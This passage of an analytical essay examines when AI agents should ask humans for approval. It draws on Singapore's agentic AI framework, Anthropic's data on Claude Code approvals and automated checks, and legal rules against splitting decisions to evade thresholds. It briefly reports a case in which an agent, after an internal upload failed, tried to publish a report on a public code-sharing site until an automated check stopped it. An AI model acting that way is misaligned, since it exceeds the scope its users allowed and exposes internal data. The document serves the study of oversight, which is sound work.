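The third option is to stop the agent only before actions that are irreversible or that reach someone outside the company. She then gets ten requests and has six minutes for each, which is enough to find the term in the contract. But the request has to include the contract, not just the question "Sign with this supplier at €3,000 a month?" Even if she finds the term and refuses, she can choose only from the three suppliers still on the list. The search filter has already removed the other eleven, and the agent didn't ask her about the filter because it changed only the agent's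 own notes.

| Checkpoint | Requests | Time for each | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 240 | 15 seconds | A single action that is plainly wrong | Harmless-looking choices that add up |
| The plan | 1 | 1 hour | A wrong aim or a missing step | Anything the agent learns later |
| Irreversible or external actions | 10 | 6 minutes | The three-year term, if the request includes the contract | The eleven suppliers who dropped out |

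An agent can also do harm by not acting. If it compares quotes for three weeks while the deadline for renewing the old cleaning contract passes, the company can no longer renew it. Checkpoints on actions would not prevent this, since there is no action to stop.

### Five criteria for interrupting an agent

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose that an agent should ask a human when an action has a significant financial or operational impact, when the model's confidence falls below a set level, when the case is unlike those the system knows, or when regulations require it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also considers whether an action is reversible and how much the agent is able to change. Apart from legal requirements, this gives five criteria:

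| Criterion | Question | Result for the cleaning contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the action? | Stops the emails, the signature and the deposit, but not the search filter |
| Scope | How much can the agent change or reach? | Suggests not giving it the power to sign |
| Cost | How much is at stake? | €3,000, €36,000 or €108,000, depending on what one counts |
| Uncertainty | How unsure is the agent? | No request, since it knows which price is lowest |
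| Novelty | Is the action unusual? | No request, if three-year contracts are normal in the trade |

The cost criterion has the same weakness as the thresholds in earlier examples. A rule that requires approval above €5,000 would not cover the contract if the software compared the threshold with the monthly payment. The rule should therefore specify that the threshold applies to the total amount the company commits to by signing.

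Scope differs from the other criteria because it can make approval unnecessary. If the agent has no access to the company's electronic signature, nobody has to rely on it to ask before signing. Uncertainty is the least reliable criterion because it depends on the agent's own estimate, and an agent can be confident about the wrong thing, as it was here when it got the price right but never considered the length.

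Under the expected-loss rule, cost and irreversibility raise the loss from a mistake, while uncertainty and novelty raise the chance of one. None of the five factors covers whether the reviewer would notice the mistake. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a case study of Dayos, a Singaporean software company that does consider this. Before Dayos let an agent handle requests to its IT department, it scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it at each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes, so Dayos doesn't rely on approval for the most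 dangerous actions.

Cheng and Cheng also point out that it matters who gets the request. The office manager knows how many rooms need cleaning, but a lawyer is more likely to check the length of the contract.

### Official guidance

Singapore's minister for digital development announced the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from her ministry, records. It is guidance for organisations that use agents, and IMDA has revised it since. The June version recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

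- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set themselves, such as a maximum purchase price.

These largely match the criteria above, except that uncertainty doesn't trigger a request for approval. IMDA suggests showing the reviewer a confidence score instead. The agent would need approval before signing the cleaning contract, because signing creates liability. Read literally, the list would also require approval for each of the eight emails, but nothing in it clearly covers the search filter.

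IMDA prefers controls built into the system over instructions in the agent's prompt, because the agent may "forget" instructions or an attacker may bypass them. It also recommends refusing an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable or if no approval policy covers that kind of action. This default is sensible for payments, but it could make a company miss a renewal deadline.

In one of IMDA's case studies, X0PA, which sells hiring software, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and at the final selection. The employer with 1,000 applicants has only the final one. A checkpoint at shortlisting would come before most of the rejections, but a recruiter who approves a list of ten names may still not have looked at the other 990 applicants.

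The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approached agents as a security issue. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST asked for comments on how to secure agents and on a concept paper about identity. Identity bears on approval because a cleaning company that receives an acceptance from an agent needs to know whether the agent has authority to give it. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) dates NIST's initiative to 17 February 2026 and lists it as under deliberation.

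The EU's AI Act and the UK data protection regulator's draft guidance can also apply to agents, depending on what the agent decides. Arranging office cleaning is not in itself one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and even those don't generally need approval for each action. The British draft concerns decisions about people. If some of the eleven missing suppliers were self-employed cleaners who lived on such contracts, the filter might have made significant decisions about them. The regulator would then ask whether a human was involved before the filter excluded them. British law could therefore apply to the filtering, which Singapore's checkpoints don't cover, but it would not apply to the signature.

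### How people use approvals

Developers seem to require approval roughly where IMDA recommends it. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 published "loops", which are reusable specifications that tell an agent when to start, what to achieve, how to check its work and when to stop. Human approval appears in 36 per cent of them, mostly before actions that destroy something, affect a live system, involve money or reach outsiders. Only one loop relies mainly on a human to check the result. The loops come from a single public catalogue and are not a random sample, and another reader might classify some differently. They also record only what their designers intended, and a designer can't ensure that the person asked for approval will read the request.

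Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. They had moved from approving actions in advance (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). The figures are self-reported, and Claude itself did much of the classification.

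Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, though 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works better for code than for contracts, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but stopping the agent doesn't undo the company's signature once the supplier has received it.

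Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in the most complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible, which would be about two in a task with 240 actions. But Anthropic could examine these actions only in isolation. Choosing a contract template is reversible and almost trivial on its own, even though it helped to commit the company for three years.

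According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions. This could be reasonable, since most of the actions are probably safe. To check whether users notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

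An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Of the 116 that it let through, the testers stopped only 6, so also requiring their approval would have achieved very little. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began replacing approval requests with this check as the default for many subscribers. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user.

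Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check would block safe ones. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence on rare mistakes, and it is a strong reason not to rely on frequent approval requests to catch errors. An automated check doesn't serve the other reasons for involving a human, such as giving someone a hearing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

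These results also count against Cheng and Cheng's suggestion that repeated approval of similar actions is a sign that an organisation may be able to automate them safely. People who approve nearly everything will also approve dangerous actions, so an organisation should first plant some mistakes and see whether the reviewers find them.

### Approving a plan instead of its steps

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but 3 per cent of single actions. They may think harder about a plan, or there may be more in it to disagree with. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they reject the right plans. Macedo cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the human check should come at the irreversible step.

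A manager who approves a plan can judge its aim, its budget, the order of the work and the kinds of action it involves. She can't judge facts that nobody has found yet, but she can decide in advance what the agent may do about them. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before they approve it, which gives them more influence than just approving or rejecting it. For example, the manager could add "no longer than twelve months" before seeing any contracts.

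Another of IMDA's case studies shows how software can enforce such limits. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of personnel issues an authorisation specifying which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. Special hardware blocks anything outside those limits, whatever the agent concludes. Setting limits in advance works well for payroll, which is much the same every month, but a cleaning contract may contain a clause that the manager didn't think to forbid, such as a ban on hiring the supplier's staff.

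Plans change as the agent works. If every change needed approval, the manager would soon be back to approving single actions, but if the agent decided which changes were important, it would be setting its own significance threshold. A workable rule would require fresh approval in three situations:

- The change breaks a limit in the approved plan.
- It adds an irreversible action, or gives information or money to someone the plan did not mention.
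- It removes a reason for which the manager approved the plan.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped the agent and prompted the user for a decision. A plan to "share the report" would cover both steps, so an approved plan should name the recipients.

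The third situation is harder to detect. The manager may have approved the plan because three suppliers would compete for the contract. If two withdraw, the agent can still carry out every remaining step, but she might now prefer to look for more suppliers. Software can detect this only if the plan records the assumption, for instance as "at least three quotes".

Approval can also expire. IMDA reports that Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy needs new permission to edit files in each session. It may also ask again about a type of command the user has already allowed if a later command of that type looks riskier. An agent with permission to email suppliers should likewise ask again before accepting an offer by email.

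Whoever judges a change should compare the new plan with the one the manager approved, not with the latest version. Suppose an agent extends the contract from twelve months to fifteen, then to eighteen, then to twenty-four. Each extension is modest, like each step Quinn's self-torturer takes, but together they double the commitment.

Leaving all of this to the request before the signature would be risky, however well someone designs it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a small, exploratory study with 20 participants per interface. When the consequence depended on several earlier steps, a clearer statement of an action's combined effect helped reviewers no more than a chronological log. The manager should therefore set the twelve-month limit in the plan, and software should block any longer contract. The final request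 should state the total commitment, include the contract, and list the suppliers that the agent excluded and why, so that the manager can say if she is willing to wait another month for a cleaner.

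## Rules against splitting, and review of the whole process

The agent that bought equipment in three orders of €4,000 would have had to ask for approval if its software had added the orders together. Public authorities in the EU already have to add up their purchases like this. Legislators and courts have also dealt with splitting in environmental, banking and tax law.

### Public contracts and Irish forests

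EU law requires public authorities to follow set procedures when they award contracts above a certain value, so an official who wants to give the work to a familiar supplier has a reason to divide it. Article 5(3) of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) bans authorities from choosing a way of calculating a purchase's value with the intention of avoiding the directive. It also bans them from dividing a purchase "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope" of the directive, unless objective reasons justify the division. The ban on dividing doesn't require proof of what the official intended.

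The rest of Article 5 requires authorities to count all the lots of a project together, including any options and renewals, and to count regular contracts of the same type over twelve months. If a service contract states no total price, they count the payments for its whole term, up to four years. If it also has no fixed term, they count 48 monthly payments. For a public authority, the cleaning contract at €3,000 a month would have counted as €108,000, or as €144,000 if it had no fixed term.

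The article allows some splitting. Authorities may award small lots without the usual procedures, for example service lots below €80,000, if these lots together make up no more than 20 per cent of the total. An office that is independently responsible for its purchases may also estimate their value separately, so an authority could try to avoid the threshold by making its offices independent.

Small projects can together harm the environment even when nobody has split a larger one. EU law requires an assessment before authorities permit projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland required one for new forests only above 70 hectares and for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, the Court of Justice held that Ireland should not have relied on size alone. Several landowners could each use government grants to plant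 slightly less than 70 hectares near one another, and nobody would assess the combined effect. The Court said member states must prevent people from evading the law by splitting projects, but its reasoning also covers a landowner who plants 60 hectares because that is all she owns.

### Cash deposits and tax plans

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. If a bank knows that one person has made several deposits on the same day, it has to add them together. Someone could still deposit $9,000 a day for a week, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to structure transactions to evade the report.

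Purpose is hard to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and learned that it would have to report a large cash payment, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury did not have to find that he knew structuring (splitting transactions to avoid a report) was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a person meant to avoid the report.

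Suspicion about purpose can also harm innocent people. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa. In 2013 the tax authorities seized almost $33,000 from her because she kept making deposits below $10,000. She said her mother had told her that larger deposits created extra paperwork for the bank. The government later returned the money and never charged her with a crime.

In tax law, American courts sometimes treat several formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the overall result. This is the step-transaction doctrine, and courts use three tests to decide when it applies:

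- Binding commitment: when the parties took the first step, they were already legally bound to take the later ones.
- End result: they planned the steps from the start as parts of a single transaction.
- Interdependence: one step would have been pointless without the others.

*Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), a Tax Court case, discusses all three. A family exchanged their McDonald's restaurants for shares in McDonald's, which was tax-free if they kept a stake in the company. They sold nearly all the shares within a year. The court treated the exchange and the sale as separate because it found that the family had meant to keep the shares when they received them.

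The three tests would give different results for some of the processes in earlier examples:

| Process | Binding commitment | End result | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five screens and a ranking | Roughly, if the software runs them without stopping | Yes, the employer wanted ten names | Not for the licence check, which is useful alone |
| Ten benefit cuts of €90 | Only if the agency has bound itself to make them all | Yes, if it planned to cut €900 | No, each cut saves money by itself |
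| A manager who reads fewer files each year | No | No | No |

None of the tests would cover gradual automation, because nobody planned it. But procurement law's method of adding related steps together works without a plan, and so does tax law's comparison of the start with the end, if courts drop the requirement that someone intended the result.

### A draft rule for the 1,000 applicants

A rule that answers the splitting argument could combine these two devices and leave purpose to the penalty:

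1. Automated steps are related if they concern the same person and can affect the same outcome, whoever supplies or runs the software.
2. The employer must treat related steps as one decision and compare the person's position after the last step with her position before the first.
3. If she has lost the outcome, a human with her application, enough time and the authority to restore her must review the case before the loss takes effect.
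4. If she has had no answer after eight weeks, she has lost the outcome.
5. A deliberate attempt to avoid the rule increases the fine, but an employer can break the rule without one.

For the employer's vacancy, the outcome is the advertised job. The five screens remove 556 applicants and the cut-off below tenth place removes another 434, so a recruiter has to review 990 cases. The recruiter would still have to review all 990 if the employer replaced the five screens with 29 smaller ones, changed their order or bought them from five suppliers.

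At twelve minutes per file, however, the 990 reviews the rule requires would take 198 hours. An exception for objective reasons, like the one in procurement law, would reduce this. If 150 of the rejected applicants lack a licence that the law requires, a recruiter could approve those rejections as a batch, leaving 840 files and 168 hours of review. Many employers would still find this too much and be tempted to rush the reviews.

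As written, the rule doesn't protect the courier whose work offers fell by a tenth each week, because she doesn't lose a single definite outcome. To cover her, the legislator has to choose what fraction of her offers she must lose before a review is required. If the fraction were half, a human would have to look at her case after the seventh cut, when her offers had fallen from 60 a week to about 29.

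The length of the comparison period also matters. Suppose the law used procurement's twelve-month period and the platform cut her offers by only 1 per cent a week. She would lose about 41 per cent in any one year, too little to trigger a review, but after two years she would get only 21 offers a week. The comparison should start from the last time a human reviewed her position, or from her first normal month if nobody ever has. A review would then be due after 69 weeks. The platform should be able to show that a fall in demand caused the loss, since couriers may all get less work in a quiet summer.

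### Why significance is harder to add up

The significance of separate steps can't be added up the way euros or hectares can. Ten contracts of €20,000 cost €200,000 in total, but an applicant who would fail all five screens has not lost five times as much as one who would fail only the first. Steps can also cancel out, as when ranking software takes off 10 points for a gap in employment and adds 10 for a good reference. Some harms have no common unit. If a bank refuses a customer a larger overdraft, sends her card late and keeps her on the phone for an hour, nobody can say whether these together are as bad as losing a mortgage.

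Thresholds measured in hectares have a similar problem. The Court objected to Ireland's thresholds partly because even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. A better way of adding up areas would not have solved this, so someone had to consider what a project would do to the land around it.

The word "related" also needs a boundary. An applicant's school marks affected her university place, which affected the degree that the second screen looks for. If the law counted back that far, it would have to treat many years of decisions as one. Banks stop at one business day and procurement officials at twelve months. Both legal limits are arbitrary, but they make the total clear. In hiring, a wider boundary would also include the harm of being shut out of an occupation because many employers use the same screen. No employer could detect this harm alone, just as no Irish landowner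 could know what all the neighbours would plant. The screen's supplier might be able to, or a regulator that collected the results.

A defender of the draft rule can reply that it counts outcomes for a person rather than adding up steps, which is possible even when nobody can say how much each step contributed. An employer's records show, for example, whether an applicant reached the manager. This answers much of the objection for jobs, loans and visas, where the outcome is definite.

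But an organisation can divide outcomes too. The employer could invite people to join a "talent pool", then record a video, and only then apply for the job. Being left out of the talent pool looks minor, though nobody outside it can get the job. The legislator would have to define the outcome as employment in a particular job, however many stages the employer puts before it. Counting outcomes for each person also does nothing about small losses to many people, such as the 3 per cent price rise.

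### Contractors who leave officials nothing to decide

Counting outcomes shows which cases need a human, but not whether the human still has anything to decide. American rules on government contractors address the second problem. They reserve "inherently governmental" functions, such as sentencing someone to prison, for federal employees, but let contractors do much of the preparatory work for officials' decisions.

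Policy Letter 11-01 (US Office of Federal Procurement Policy, 2011) limits how much of this preparation a contractor may do. A contractor may develop options or recommend one if an official can override the contractor, but its work may not be so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's decision. The official's approval must also be meaningful. It is a "rubber stamp" if the official depends completely on the contractor's knowledge and can't evaluate its draft or consider alternatives.

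Some commenters on the draft letter wanted agencies to look mainly at how much discretion officials kept. The Office agreed that this was relevant but also wanted agencies to consider what kind of discretion the contractor had, and whether time pressure would limit officials' power of final approval. Looking at the discretion officials keep is especially useful for software, since the hiring manager, for example, has full discretion over ten applicants but none over the other 990.

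The letter doesn't apply this idea consistently, because it also encourages agencies to classify work task by task. In its table of examples, selecting and interviewing federal staff is work for officials, while screening résumés under the agency's guidelines is "closely associated" work that a contractor may do. Under that classification, a contractor that rejected 990 applicants and sent the agency ten names would only have screened résumés. The agency would see the problem only if it applied the pre-emption test to the whole process. About 30,000 people sent a form letter asking the Office to also reserve closely associated work for federal employees. The Office refused because agencies would lose access to contractors' expertise, and it required closer supervision instead.

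The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, is stricter about hiring. As of March 2026, its *Subpart 7.5* (2026) reserves the "selection or non-selection" of federal staff for officials. A rejection by the second screen is clearly a non-selection, so a contractor arguably could not run that screen. But the subpart doesn't contain the pre-emption test, although the Office planned in 2011 to have the regulation changed to match its letter. Under the subpart, agencies deciding what a contractor may do only have to emphasise how far the circumstances restrict officials' discretion and responsibility.

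It is unclear how much weight the letter still carries. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the regulation, has also proposed new versions of several parts. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the proposal would move the text on inherently governmental functions from Part 7 to Part 37, which covers service contracts.

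The subpart covers contracts for services, so it may not apply to an agency that runs its own screening software. The reasoning still applies, because an official can depend on a program as completely as on a contractor. She may even be worse off with a program, since she could call a contractor and ask why a name is missing.

### Three alternatives to choosing a step

A legislator could also require an assessment of the whole process before anyone uses it, make named people responsible for how it works, or give rejected applicants a human review afterwards. She would not have to find the right step for any of these. The table compares them with the draft rule, using the example of an employer that fills 50 similar vacancies a year. The hours are assumptions, except for the 198 already calculated.

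| Requirement | Whom it protects best | Hours per vacancy | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft aggregation rule | Every rejected applicant | 198 | Reviewers in a hurry approve everything |
| Assessment before use | Groups that the process treats badly | 4 | Mistakes about unusual people |
| Human ownership of design choices | People close to a badly chosen cut-off | 7 | Misread files, and owners who don't understand the software |
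| Review after a rejection | People who appeal | 15 | Most of those wrongly rejected don't appeal |

An assessment of the whole process can find faults that tests of individual steps miss, such as small differences between the pass rates of men and women that compound over five screens. It also helps people who never find out that software rejected them. If the assessment takes 200 hours a year, that is four hours per vacancy.

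The assessment should include what people do with the software's output. Palmiotto argues that the categories in EU law miss most real systems, which take over parts of a decision without replacing the official. She mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which software assessed families' risk of fraud but did not make the decisions. Thousands of families went into debt after accusations of fraud, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. Examining only the risk scores would not have shown how officials treated the families with high scores.

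Lazcoz and de Hert would use the GDPR's impact assessments to check human involvement, which they want to treat as part of an organisation's duty to account for its processing instead of mainly as an individual right. They think organisations' discretion in these assessments leaves room to base human intervention on evidence. That discretion also lets an employer set itself an easy test, so a regulator should be able to repeat the test with its own applications.

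Human ownership means a named person approves each choice that determines who gets through. The employer has about seven such choices: the five pass marks, the weights in the ranking and the cut-off below tenth place. There is a precedent in American purchasing rules, which allow only officials to approve job descriptions and performance standards for federal staff.

An owner has to understand what her choices do, as the tracing condition for meaningful human control also requires. Suppose a pass mark of 60 rejects 150 people and a mark of 65 would reject 240. Before raising the mark, she could read 30 of the 90 additional files in six hours. If 12 of the 30 people deserve an interview, the higher mark would probably exclude about 36 good candidates for each vacancy. Nobody would learn this from reviewing rejections one at a time. But even a well-chosen pass mark doesn't help an applicant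 whose degree the software overlooked. The choices inside a model that learned from past hiring decisions are also hard to own, because the model may have no separate pass marks. The owner can then choose only the data, the goal and the final cut-off.

Of the three alternatives, only a right to review afterwards, like Colorado's, gives an applicant a hearing about her own case. Regulators can also enforce it. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because the company lacked the safeguards in Article 22(3), which include human intervention on request.

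Reviews take little time, mainly because few people use their right to one. Suppose the software rejects 990 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and 3 per cent of the 990 ask for a review. At half an hour each, these 30 or so reviews take about 15 hours. If wrongly rejected people are no more likely to appeal than anyone else, only one or two of the 50 will appeal. Even if 15 per cent of them do, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will restore only seven or eight.

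Applicants whom the software removes early are in the weakest position. Someone who reached the interview may remember a question that went badly, but someone who failed the second screen gets the same polite letter whether she has no degree or the software misread her CV. If the letter told her that the software had found no degree, she could spot a mistake at once, and adding this would cost the employer almost nothing.

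The employer can look for mistakes without waiting for appeals. While the vacancy is still open, a recruiter could read 100 randomly chosen rejections in 20 hours and would expect to find about five mistakes. If three of them involved foreign degrees, she could search for everyone the second screen had rejected for the same reason and put them back in the process, including those who had not complained.
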